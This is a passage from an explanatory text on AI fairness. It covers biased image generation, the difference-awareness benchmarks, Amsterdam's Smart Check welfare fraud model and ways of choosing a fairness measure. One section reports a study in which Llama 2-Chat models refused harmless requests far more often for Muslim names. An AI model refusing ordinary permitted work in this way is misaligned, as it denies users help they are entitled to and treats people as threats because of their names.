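The race of the person in a generated image can be historically wrong for a Nazi soldier, but not for a doctor. Demographic parity cannot detect this error because its equation does not include historical facts. Kong understandably also considers the pictures disrespectful. Although equal shares can weaken a social hierarchy, they can also conceal one. A picture of a racially mixed Nazi army hides the racial hierarchy on which the Nazi state rested, and a picture of an Indigenous Founding Father hides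 whom the founders excluded.

A developer could limit demographic balancing to prompts that neither state nor imply a person's race or gender. That would have prevented the images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, but the model would have to identify those prompts correctly.

Fair representation is harder to define for images of crime. Kong, following Chien and Danks, objects that swapping one group for another does not neutralise a harmful image. Suppose a generator shows poor South Asian women when a user asks for people shoplifting groceries. Replacing them with wealthy-looking white men would misrepresent who steals food and why, and would do little to improve how the model portrays South Asian women. Showing groups in proportion to their share of offenders would not solve this either, because the obvious source for those shares is arrest records, which depend on whom the police watch.

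Balancing works better in a case that Kong's team found. They asked language models from large South Korean companies for a story involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. The request contained no evidence against either character, so making each guilty half the time would remove a real bias. The two versions would still not be equally harmful, because only a Pakistani murderer fits a prejudice that some readers already hold.

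Some developers try to remove harmful content altogether. Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested how well this had worked in Llama 2-Chat, a family of models that Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. They started from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful sentences that Meta had used to check the models. They identified the stereotype behind each sentence and wrote a harmless prompt that touched on it. For the stereotype that Muslims are terrorists, the model had to complete a sentence about someone who "got into the plane to". The model had him fly to Hawaii when his name was John, but refused to complete the sentence when it was Mohammed, on the grounds that it should not refer to harmful or violent acts.

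The researchers ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four models and labelled all 21,504 replies by hand. Llama 1, an older model with less safety training, made a harmful association in 6 percent of its replies and never refused. The Llama 2-Chat models almost never gave a harmful answer, but they refused often, and more often for Muslim names. In the table, a harmful refusal is one whose explanation contains a harmful association.

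| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Muslim names | 22% | 27% | 40% |
| Refusals, white American names | 2% | 4% | 26% |
| Harmful refusals, all names | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The largest model suggested an art class for John's children, but it refused to suggest an activity for Mohammed's children and warned against promoting violence towards children. A toxicity classifier of the type Meta had used still rated every reply as non-toxic, because the refusals were polite.

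These models date from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a toxicity test while treating a man's name as a threat. Removing content and judging each reply by its tone both failed here. Comparing refusal rates across groups exposed the problem, but equal rates would not be enough, because a model that also refused to let John board the plane would pass.

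Kong also worries about praise for women. Mickel and colleagues found that language models increasingly associate women with excellence, academic achievement and inspiration. Kong thinks these associations support the idea that success depends on individual effort, and so shift blame to women who face barriers. This objection is harder to establish than the others because it depends on what readers conclude from the praise.

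### Difference awareness

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues trace failures like Gemini's to treating every difference between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for language models. A model could do well on 32 of them by ignoring group identity.

They also found that benchmark designers rarely specify what makes an answer right. Facts settle a descriptive question, such as which religious group faces persecution in a country. The answer to a normative question, such as who should get a loan, depends on a value that the designer ought to state. Many benchmarks test correlations, for example by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". Their designers don't say whether the completions should match the world as it is or as it should be.

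Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of their own, four descriptive and four normative.

| Benchmark | Type | A difference the model should recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Togo had a larger share of Christians than Sierra Leone in 2010 |
| Occupation | Descriptive | Black Americans were overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020 |
| Law | Descriptive | A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews |
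| Asylum | Descriptive | In 2014, Protestants from Mexico had a better claim of religious persecution than Catholics |
| Assumptions | Normative | Assuming that a man could not follow a discussion is more harmful if he uses a wheelchair |
| Phrases | Normative | A joke about needing loans to buy food is more harmful about Africans than about Europeans |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts than white ones |
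| Cultural appropriation | Normative | A white contestant should avoid wearing a war bonnet in a costume contest with a cash prize, but a Lakota contestant need not |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions in which the groups differ and 1,000 in which they do not. The question about the war bonnet, for example, has a counterpart about a tiara, which anyone may wear. Many questions are rewordings, so the 1,000 legal questions of each kind come from 66 scenarios.

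The scores use counts of the model's answers. When the groups differ, let A be the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong one, and C the number of times it answers that there is no difference. When the groups do not differ, let D and E be the number of times it picks one group or the other anyway. Then

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

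Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of the 1,000 questions with a difference and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 without one. Its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always picked a group could score 1 for difference awareness but at most 0.5 for contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from Meta, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between September and December 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o were the fairest on two popular existing benchmarks, scoring 0.95 or higher, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant raised both scores in the five models where the researchers could check,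 so it does not simply explain the low scores.

They then told three of the larger models to be unbiased, using four prompts adapted from earlier research. One prompt asked for an answer that "does not rely on stereotypes". Another warned of lawsuits over discrimination either against or in favour of marginalised groups. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the normative benchmarks, but some factual answers changed too. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was.

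Asylum was the exception, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the prompts led the models to accept one group's claim when they would otherwise have rejected both. Prompts that instead encouraged attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so a single instruction is unlikely to teach a model when a difference matters.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), a follow-up from October, hypothesises that models can often recognise the relevant difference, but fall back on equal treatment because they have to identify the difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Separating the two steps worked significantly better than asking for an answer in one step across four benchmarks and ten models, the largest with trillions of parameters.

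### When a difference should matter

A high score for difference awareness is good only if the answer key is right. For the descriptive benchmarks, evidence mostly determines the right answer. For example, the share of Christians in Togo is the same regardless of who benefits from the answer. The legal benchmark reflects American law at the end of 2024, including exceptions that some people consider unjust. A model that gives legal information should still report those exceptions.

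Each normative benchmark depends on a value. In two of them, an insult or assumption does more harm if it confirms a stereotype about a marginalised group. The cultural appropriation benchmark assumes that members of a dominant group should not profit from a subordinate group's culture at that group's expense, which is why its costume contest has a cash prize. The affirmative action benchmark assumes that employers should correct for past discrimination.

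Someone who holds the anti-classification view would mark the affirmative action answers wrong and read a high score as evidence of bias. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject a benchmark's values. They advise users to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose and not to average the eight scores. This approach is reasonable, but it means the scores cannot convince someone who rejects the values behind them that a model is fair.

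Wang and colleagues still compare rates to decide where equal treatment should give way to affirmative action. They selected well-paid occupations in which a minority's share was less than 75 percent of its share of the whole workforce, a cut-off that resembles the four-fifths rule in hiring.

One proposed general guide is John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle fits affirmative action well but has little to do with census facts or with who may wear a war bonnet. Anderson's idea of a hierarchy of esteem explains more of the normative answers. The joke about loans is worse when it is about Africans because it draws on an existing stereotype.

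Neither facts nor a stated value determines how to depict "a doctor", and in this case Wang and colleagues favour giving the user a choice. Translation software can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the gender-neutral Turkish sentence, which avoids having to find the correct ratio of women to men. Chien and Danks, whom Kong follows on this point, similarly want language models to show several candidate answers and the contradictions in their sources instead of a single polished reply. An illustrator could choose among several pictures, but this would not help if another program had sent the request and nobody was there to choose.

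### Misrecognition

Another common approach is to make depictions of groups more accurate. Researchers survey a group's members, train a model to match their answers and measure how close it gets. Engelmann and Susser think this approach rests on a mistake about what makes a depiction unjust. In their view, a stereotyped or demeaning depiction is unjust because it lowers people's social status, which makes it harder for them to take part in society as equals. They call this misrecognition.

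They take their standard from Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all adults "interact with one another as peers". She calls this parity of participation and sets two conditions for it. People must have enough material resources to take part, and institutions must not uphold cultural values that systematically devalue some kinds of people, whether by exaggerating their difference or by failing to acknowledge it.

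Either condition can fail while the other is met. Fraser gives the example of a Black Wall Street banker who has plenty of money but cannot get a taxi to stop for him. Conversely, a worker may lose his livelihood because a company moves production abroad, even though no one looked down on his work. Engelmann and Susser find her theory highly plausible but say their argument does not depend on its details.

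Fraser accepts a group's demand for recognition only if the group can show that established cultural values lower its standing relative to other groups. Same-sex couples could show this when the law excluded them from marriage. White supremacists who complain that living beside other races hurts their self-esteem cannot, because meeting their demand would subordinate everyone else. Fraser also considers standing within the group, so a religious minority cannot demand recognition for practices that lower the standing of its own women.

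Suppose an image generator depicts a small religious minority's weddings exactly like the majority's. Members of the minority could argue that the images present the majority's customs as the only real ones, which would meet the test between groups. If the minority's leaders then asked for pictures in which the bride always walks behind the groom, women in the community could object under the test within the group, even if the detail was accurate.

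Engelmann and Susser argue against relying on accuracy mainly because an accurate picture can support a hierarchy. Safiya Noble found that image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women, which roughly matched the American workforce at the time. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing a higher share of women among doctors than the workforce has, though they admit that this could make a model less reliable and less trusted.

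It is also unclear who may decide what represents a group accurately. A company that consults a community still chooses the participants and the topics, and can ignore the answers. Cultures also have no fixed boundaries, and even with better consultation, their members would disagree about what belongs to them. Training on human ratings can hide this disagreement, because developers usually combine the ratings into a single numerical reward. If 60 of 100 raters prefer one depiction and 40 prefer another, the model may learn to produce the majority's choice nearly every time.

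Fraser's standard gives more plausible results than accuracy does when applied to Gemini's images. Images that overstate the share of women among doctors and images of Asian Nazi soldiers are both inaccurate, but the doctor images may weaken a social hierarchy, while the soldier images hide one. Accuracy still has value of its own, because a student who asks for a picture of a medieval battle and gets the wrong weapons has received a false answer, even if no group loses standing. Engelmann and Susser can accept this, since they claim only that inaccuracy alone is not injustice.

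### A standard without a procedure

Fraser writes that her standard, parity of participation, "cannot be calculated by an algorithmic metric or method". People have to argue in public about whether a pattern of cultural values keeps some of them from participating as equals, and whether a proposed remedy would create a new injustice. Engelmann and Susser accept this and conclude that engineers and experts should not settle such questions in private.

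Developers cannot wait for this debate to end, because any model they release will show some proportion of women among the doctors it depicts. Public argument also needs evidence, since Engelmann and Susser hold that an inaccurate depiction is unjust only if someone can reasonably show that it impedes a group's participation. This requires counting outputs to establish that a pattern exists, and studying the people who see them to establish that it affects anyone's standing.

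Many developers want to measure representational harms but cannot use the existing measures. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. All had rejected at least one public measure as unsuitable, and no more than two used the same measure. One interviewee found that a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detection often just contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about using any public test questions because the questions might have been in a model's training data.

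Even with a good measure, a developer may not know when to act. One of the 12 described getting a number and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Another gave low priority to measuring harms that had no clear remedy. Twelve volunteers cannot show how common these problems are. But if other developers set priorities in the same way, they will tend to neglect the harms that Engelmann and Susser emphasise, because a developer cannot repair a group's low status by adjusting a model.

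### What current evaluations leave out

Engelmann and Susser describe three ways in which researchers identify representational harm. Some count associations over many outputs, which amounts to testing for demographic parity. They might check, for example, whether image searches tend to show women as "beautiful" and men as "leaders". Others check single outputs against a list of harms, such as demeaning a group. Still others look for what is missing, such as a group's own symbols and customs.

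Checking individual outputs requires a clear list of harms. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) supplies one based on the philosophical study of what people do by saying things. It is meant to define the harms before they are measured, so that disputes over definition and measurement stay separate. Jacobs and Wallach called for a similar separation between a construct and its operationalization.

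*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers, in a search that ended in February 2024. Of the 367 measures that concerned fairness, 87.5 percent assessed the model or its output. Many of the 791 had little connection to where people experience harm, and their designers gave little guidance on what result should lead to a change.

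Developers also publish little about bias, according to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators. It found that developers' reporting on bias was declining, while outsiders covered it more broadly and more rigorously. The study left out effects on people and society, such as greater inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. That limit was sensible for a survey of model evaluations, but Fraser's standard depends on those effects.

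Raman and colleagues propose dividing the work to close part of this gap. Since the companies that supply general-purpose models cannot guarantee fair results in every use, they should disclose whom they supply and study how their design choices affect fairness. The organisations that build the models into products should test them where people use them, and disclose how they personalise the results. A school could check a generator's pictures of historical events, and a bank could check whether its chatbot refuses to help customers named Mohammed. Raman and colleagues concede that this information does not guarantee accountability. A customer might learn that the chatbot treats his name as a threat but be unable to make the bank fix it.

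## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was a model that picked out welfare applications for the city of Amsterdam to investigate. The city tested it for fairness before using it, as developers usually do, and again once real decisions depended on it. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged far more non-Western applicants than Western ones, and city data scientists adjusted it until that gap nearly vanished. New gaps appeared in a live pilot in 2023, and the city stopped the project that November.

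The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. The city gave them several versions of the model, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The reporters had to trust the officials' totals, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

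### What the city wanted to avoid

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) blames the scandal partly on a discriminatory algorithm that the tax authority used to look for fraud, although how much the algorithm contributed remains unclear. Critics objected that it factored in whether a parent was Dutch.

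Rotterdam used a risk model for welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes its 315 inputs, which included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year, although its own evaluation found the model only 50 percent more accurate than choosing people at random. To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters scored everyone in the training data twice, once as a man and once as a woman. They found that the model gave higher risk scores to women, as well as to parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. Rotterdam's developers had written a test for such disparities, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

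Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to do better. Caseworkers screened each application and could pass it to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures cited in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city might have "wrongly harassed people".

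The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in more of them. It projected that the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### How Smart Check chose applications

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates how much each input raises or lowers the score and adds up the effects. Officials could therefore see why an application had scored highly. The model had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, income, assets, housing and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity.

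Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a national list of government algorithms, one employee would check whether the application deserved investigation and another would investigate it. An employee from a different department then decided whether to grant the benefit.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered mistakes as well as fraud. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. The data also came only from people whom officials had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

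### The measure the city chose

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, out of the whole group) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

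The non-Dutch group fared worse on three of these measures, but the model was less fair to Dutch applicants by predictive parity, because its flags on them were more often wrong. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials had considered how being investigated without cause affects people, and they wanted groups to bear that burden equally. They thought the share of flags that were wrong measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

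The false positive share differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on the base rate, p:

false positive share = (1 - p) × false positive rate

The figures in the table imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants had the "investigation-worthy" label. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 percent, the same as the Dutch one, its measure would have been fully satisfied. But among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The measure is therefore better suited to assessing the total burden on a community than to assessing how the model treats an honest applicant.

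### Reweighting the data

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

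Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers too. They had the opposite tendencies, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. But the model's gaps were larger overall, and its developers knew the city would cancel the project unless they reduced them.

They used reweighting, which makes some training cases count more than others. The hypothetical example below shows one common way to set the weights.

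| Past investigations | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Before reweighting, 40 percent of the Western group and 60 percent of the non-Western group have the label. Afterwards, the weighted share is 50 percent in both groups. The model is then less likely to raise the score for an input, such as a housing situation, merely because that input is more common among non-Western applicants.

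Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions, and the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating.

The developers corrected only for nationality, so the gap between men and women remained. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap grew. The city had not checked for this. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also widened.

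The city nevertheless stated in its register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still includes that claim, though the city now lists Smart Check as out of use.

### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences for applicants. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

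| | Between men and women | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More women wrongly flagged | More Dutch nationals |
| Original model | Men 14% more likely | Non-Dutch 30% more likely, non-Western almost twice as likely |
| Reweighted model in tests | More men | Western and non-Western almost equal |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Women 22% more likely | More Dutch nationals |

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The reporters found that investigations increased and that the model was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could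 not compare the two on the same applications. It is therefore hard to establish which was better.

### Why the balance did not last

The threshold was part of the problem. The model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. If the true share among new applicants were 7 percent, and they otherwise resembled the people in the training data, a score of 0.56 would correspond to only about a 9 percent chance that an application deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it could easily have reduced wrong flags.

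A change in base rates can also change the result of the city's fairness measure. In the earlier calculation, false positive rates of 26 percent for Dutch applicants and 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants gave both groups a false positive share of 13.7 percent. If the model kept those rates in a population where only 7 percent of each group deserved investigation, the shares would be 24 and 32 percent. The model would no longer be balanced by the city's measure, even though it flagged blameless people in each group at the same rate as before.

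But this would have disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, and in the pilot the model disadvantaged Dutch ones. Something else must have changed, and nobody has established what. The past investigations may have been a poor guide to applicants in general. If caseworkers tended to investigate Dutch people on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found a problem, and the data would have made non-Dutch people look more suspicious than they were. "Investigation-worthy" was also a matter of judgment, so the measured gaps could have shifted if investigators in the pilot applied the label differently.

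Chance is another possible explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 50 of the men and 61 of the women, a gap of 22 percent. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a difference at least this large would arise more than a quarter of the time. If it had wrongly flagged four times as many of each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Under the original assumptions, the city would need more than 10,000 applications to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a gap.

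Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, this would have added at most about 6,400 applications, so the answer might still have been unclear. The apparent success of reweighting was also based on limited data. When officials later repeated parts of the analysis for the reporters, they could not reproduce the original training and test split, and some of the results differed by more than rounding could explain.

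Small numbers are an even greater problem for combinations of traits. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model balanced by nationality could still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Dividing the 1,600 applicants by sex, nationality and parenthood would produce eight groups averaging 200 people. In the example above, the average group would contain about 14 wrongly flagged people, so only the largest gaps between groups would be detectable.

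### The objections of welfare recipients

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, two months before the first results on bias, the council advised the city to abandon Smart Check.

One of the council's objections concerned unequal treatment. The model used year of birth at the time, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of possible fraud. The developers removed age and reduced the number of inputs.

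The council's other objections would have applied even if the model had treated all groups equally. It thought processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The 3 percent figure makes the complaint about proportionality serious. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a good model catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging only 5 percent of the 970 legitimate ones. That is about 49 applications, so about two-thirds of the people it flags have not committed fraud. The model also has to process the data of all 1,000 applicants to find the 24. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes, since people who receive too much may have to repay it later and fall into debt.

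Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said of Smart Check, "We distrusted it from the start". She agreed that caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, claimants' duty to document every change in their circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. Henk Kroon, who assists claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that a model would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

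A welfare recipient named Ceylan makes similar demands in a dissertation by Kersing (2026). Ceylan wants citizens to be able to see every file and note that a municipality holds on them, and says that nothing should "happen without our knowledge". In Anderson's terms, these are complaints about domination, because officials can search a claimant's bank records and home without the claimant having an easy way to find out why.

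The evidence on how claimants feel is mixed. In *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam conceded that social security had come to revolve too much around distrust and control. But it also reported that between 81 and 93 percent of welfare applicants who answered a survey gave the city satisfactory marks or better for friendliness, respect and trust. The results may be too favourable, because they come only from people willing to answer a survey from the office that handles their benefits. They still count against the idea that nearly every applicant feels humiliated.

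### The city's case and the decision to stop

Smart Check's defenders argue that the city was already choosing people to investigate, and that its caseworkers were biased. They say a model applies the same rule to everyone, and officials can inspect and correct that rule. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than humans when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

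De Zwart thought the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment, and in early November 2023 he advised it to stop. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. De Koning said the team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased. In April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

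Stopping was reasonable because the pilot had shown no clear benefit to weigh against the possible discrimination. But the decision did not help the women and Dutch nationals whom caseworkers wrongly flagged. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of June 2025, had postponed it several times. According to the 2024 letter, a second employee checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice, but the city could not learn from either measure whether the gaps had closed.

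### What a better measure could have fixed

Several of the problems were statistical, and the city could have reduced them with better data. It could have investigated a random sample of applications and used the results to train and test the model. This would have shown how many applicants in each group had made serious errors. The city could also have had caseworkers screen the pilot applications separately, to learn whether the model was an improvement. It could have compared error rates by parental status as well as nationality, and raised the threshold.

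The national benefits service, Dienst Toeslagen, now describes random samples as the foundation of its checks. Random selection gives every group the same chance of a check and does not mark anyone as suspicious. However, inspectors find fewer errors for each blameless person they check, a ratio that Smart Check was meant to improve.

No measure of the gap between groups could have answered the objection that people who apply for welfare should not be treated as suspects. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home. That policy satisfied demographic parity and error-rate parity, since everyone got a visit, but it treated everyone who asked for help as a possible cheat. If Smart Check had worked as planned, fewer people would have been investigated. This would have benefited claimants, including those who object to being distrusted, but investigators would have kept the same powers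 over the people they still investigated.

More openness would have answered part of the objection about democratic control. Amsterdam published the model's inputs and shared its code, which Rotterdam did only after long negotiations. But elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor from the Green Party, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Some of the Participation Council's advice changed the model, but the council could not stop the experiment.

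The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which uses Smart Check as an example, summarizes research on benefit recipients' views. It reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly, and that they still rejected its use in welfare decisions. This suggests that many recipients object to more than the lack of a remedy for mistakes. Appeals are still useful, because a claimant who wins one avoids a real harm whether or not she trusts the system.

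Someone following Green's flowchart would have asked whether the city should investigate claimants so intensively before asking how to select them. Amsterdam could not decide this alone because, according to its spokesperson, national law obliges municipalities to punish. The law is now changing. *Participatiewet in Balans* (2025), a note from the Dutch municipality of Sliedrecht, attributes the reform partly to welfare recipients' feeling that officials distrust them.

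De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam does have a tool with a related purpose, called DIAfragma. According to the Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* entry, the city has used it since July 2022 to combine data on low-income households, because its poverty department wants everyone who is eligible for assistance schemes to use them. A mistake by a tool like this could lead the city to offer help unnecessarily or fail to offer it, which is less frightening than a home visit. The Participation Council's concern about how much personal data the city processes would still apply.

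## How practitioners choose a definition

Amsterdam's officials chose their fairness measure because they wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on every group. Many developers have no such reason to prefer one measure, and the available measures conflict. Researchers have published several methods for choosing a measure, but interviews with developers suggest that few teams reach the point of choosing one.

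### Decision trees

Ruf and Detyniecki proposed the Fairness Compass, a flowchart of questions that leads a developer to a single definition of fairness, in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). A companion paper, *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), lists typical questions for such a flowchart: whether a policy already applies, whether the developer has records of the true outcome, whether those records may be biased, and which type of error matters most. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models, has a similar flowchart that also separates decisions that punish people from decisions that help them. The worse error is usually flagging someone wrongly in a decision that punishes, and leaving out someone who should have been helped in a decision that helps.

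A hypothetical loan model shows how such a tree works. The model predicts repayment, so a false negative means refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 800 | 500 |
| Approved and would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Share of approved people who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Share of people who would repay but are refused | 10% | 25% |
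| Share of people who would default but are approved | 40% | 12.5% |

The bank first checks whether a policy requires it to approve both groups at the same rate. If so, the tree leads to demographic parity, which the model does not satisfy. The rest of this example assumes there is no such policy.

Next, the bank has to consider whether it knows who would repay. Lenders usually know this only for the people they approved, so they cannot compute error rates for all applicants. Suppose this bank once lent to a random sample of applicants, so it has good estimates for everyone.

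The bank then decides which error is worse, and this determines which group has the grievance. If a loan is a form of help, the worse error is to refuse people who would have repaid. The model refuses more of these people in group b, so the bank should approve more of that group's members. But a loan that someone cannot repay can ruin that person's credit. If the bank considers this worse, it should compare the people who would default, and the model approves far more of them in group a.

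*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) argues that developers can properly use the Fairness Compass, a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, only if they already have a view of fairness that tells them how to answer its questions. One set of answers leads to demographic parity, and another leads to equal false positive rates, the measure needed to prevent the unequal long-term effects that Liu and colleagues found in lending.

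The same difficulty arises with bail. *FairCompass* (2023), which describes software built around the tree, reports that someone using the software on the COMPAS data could reasonably arrive at demographic parity, a measure that neither ProPublica nor Northpointe had argued for. Demographic parity makes sense for someone who distrusts arrest records, but a user who trusted them could arrive at a different measure.

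The trees are more useful for recording reasons. In the online version of the Fairness Compass, developers can note why they gave each answer, so a rejected applicant or a regulator could see exactly where they disagree.

A relational egalitarian would also want to know why fewer people in group b would repay. Suppose banks avoided group b's neighbourhoods for decades, and this bank still charges the group more interest. At group a's interest rate, 700 people in group b would repay instead of 600. A developer who follows the tree takes the 600 as given and looks for a better threshold. Someone who starts from the bank's treatment of those neighbourhoods, as Green's flowchart would suggest, first lowers group b's interest rate and then measures again.

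The relational question can also change whether a loan is judged to help the borrower. Suppose the contract lets the bank take payments directly from wages and change the terms without appeal. Approving more people in group b would equalise the false negative rates, but it would also put more of them in the bank's power. The bank should change the contract before it tries to lend to more people.

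### Assumptions about the world

Friedler and colleagues proposed choosing a measure based on one's beliefs about the data. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) explains and extends this method, which separates the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as skill at a job, from the evidence available, such as a CV.

People with the "what you see is what you get" worldview think the evidence is about equally good for every group, so they treat measured differences as real. People with the "we're all equal" worldview think the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so they attribute measured differences to faulty measurement. Friedler and colleagues' argument supports demographic parity when the measurement is biased and the groups are equal, and counts against it when the measurement is sound. If 800 people in each group would repay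 the bank's loans, but its records wrongly show 200 of the 800 in group b as defaulters, equal approval rates would correct the mistake.

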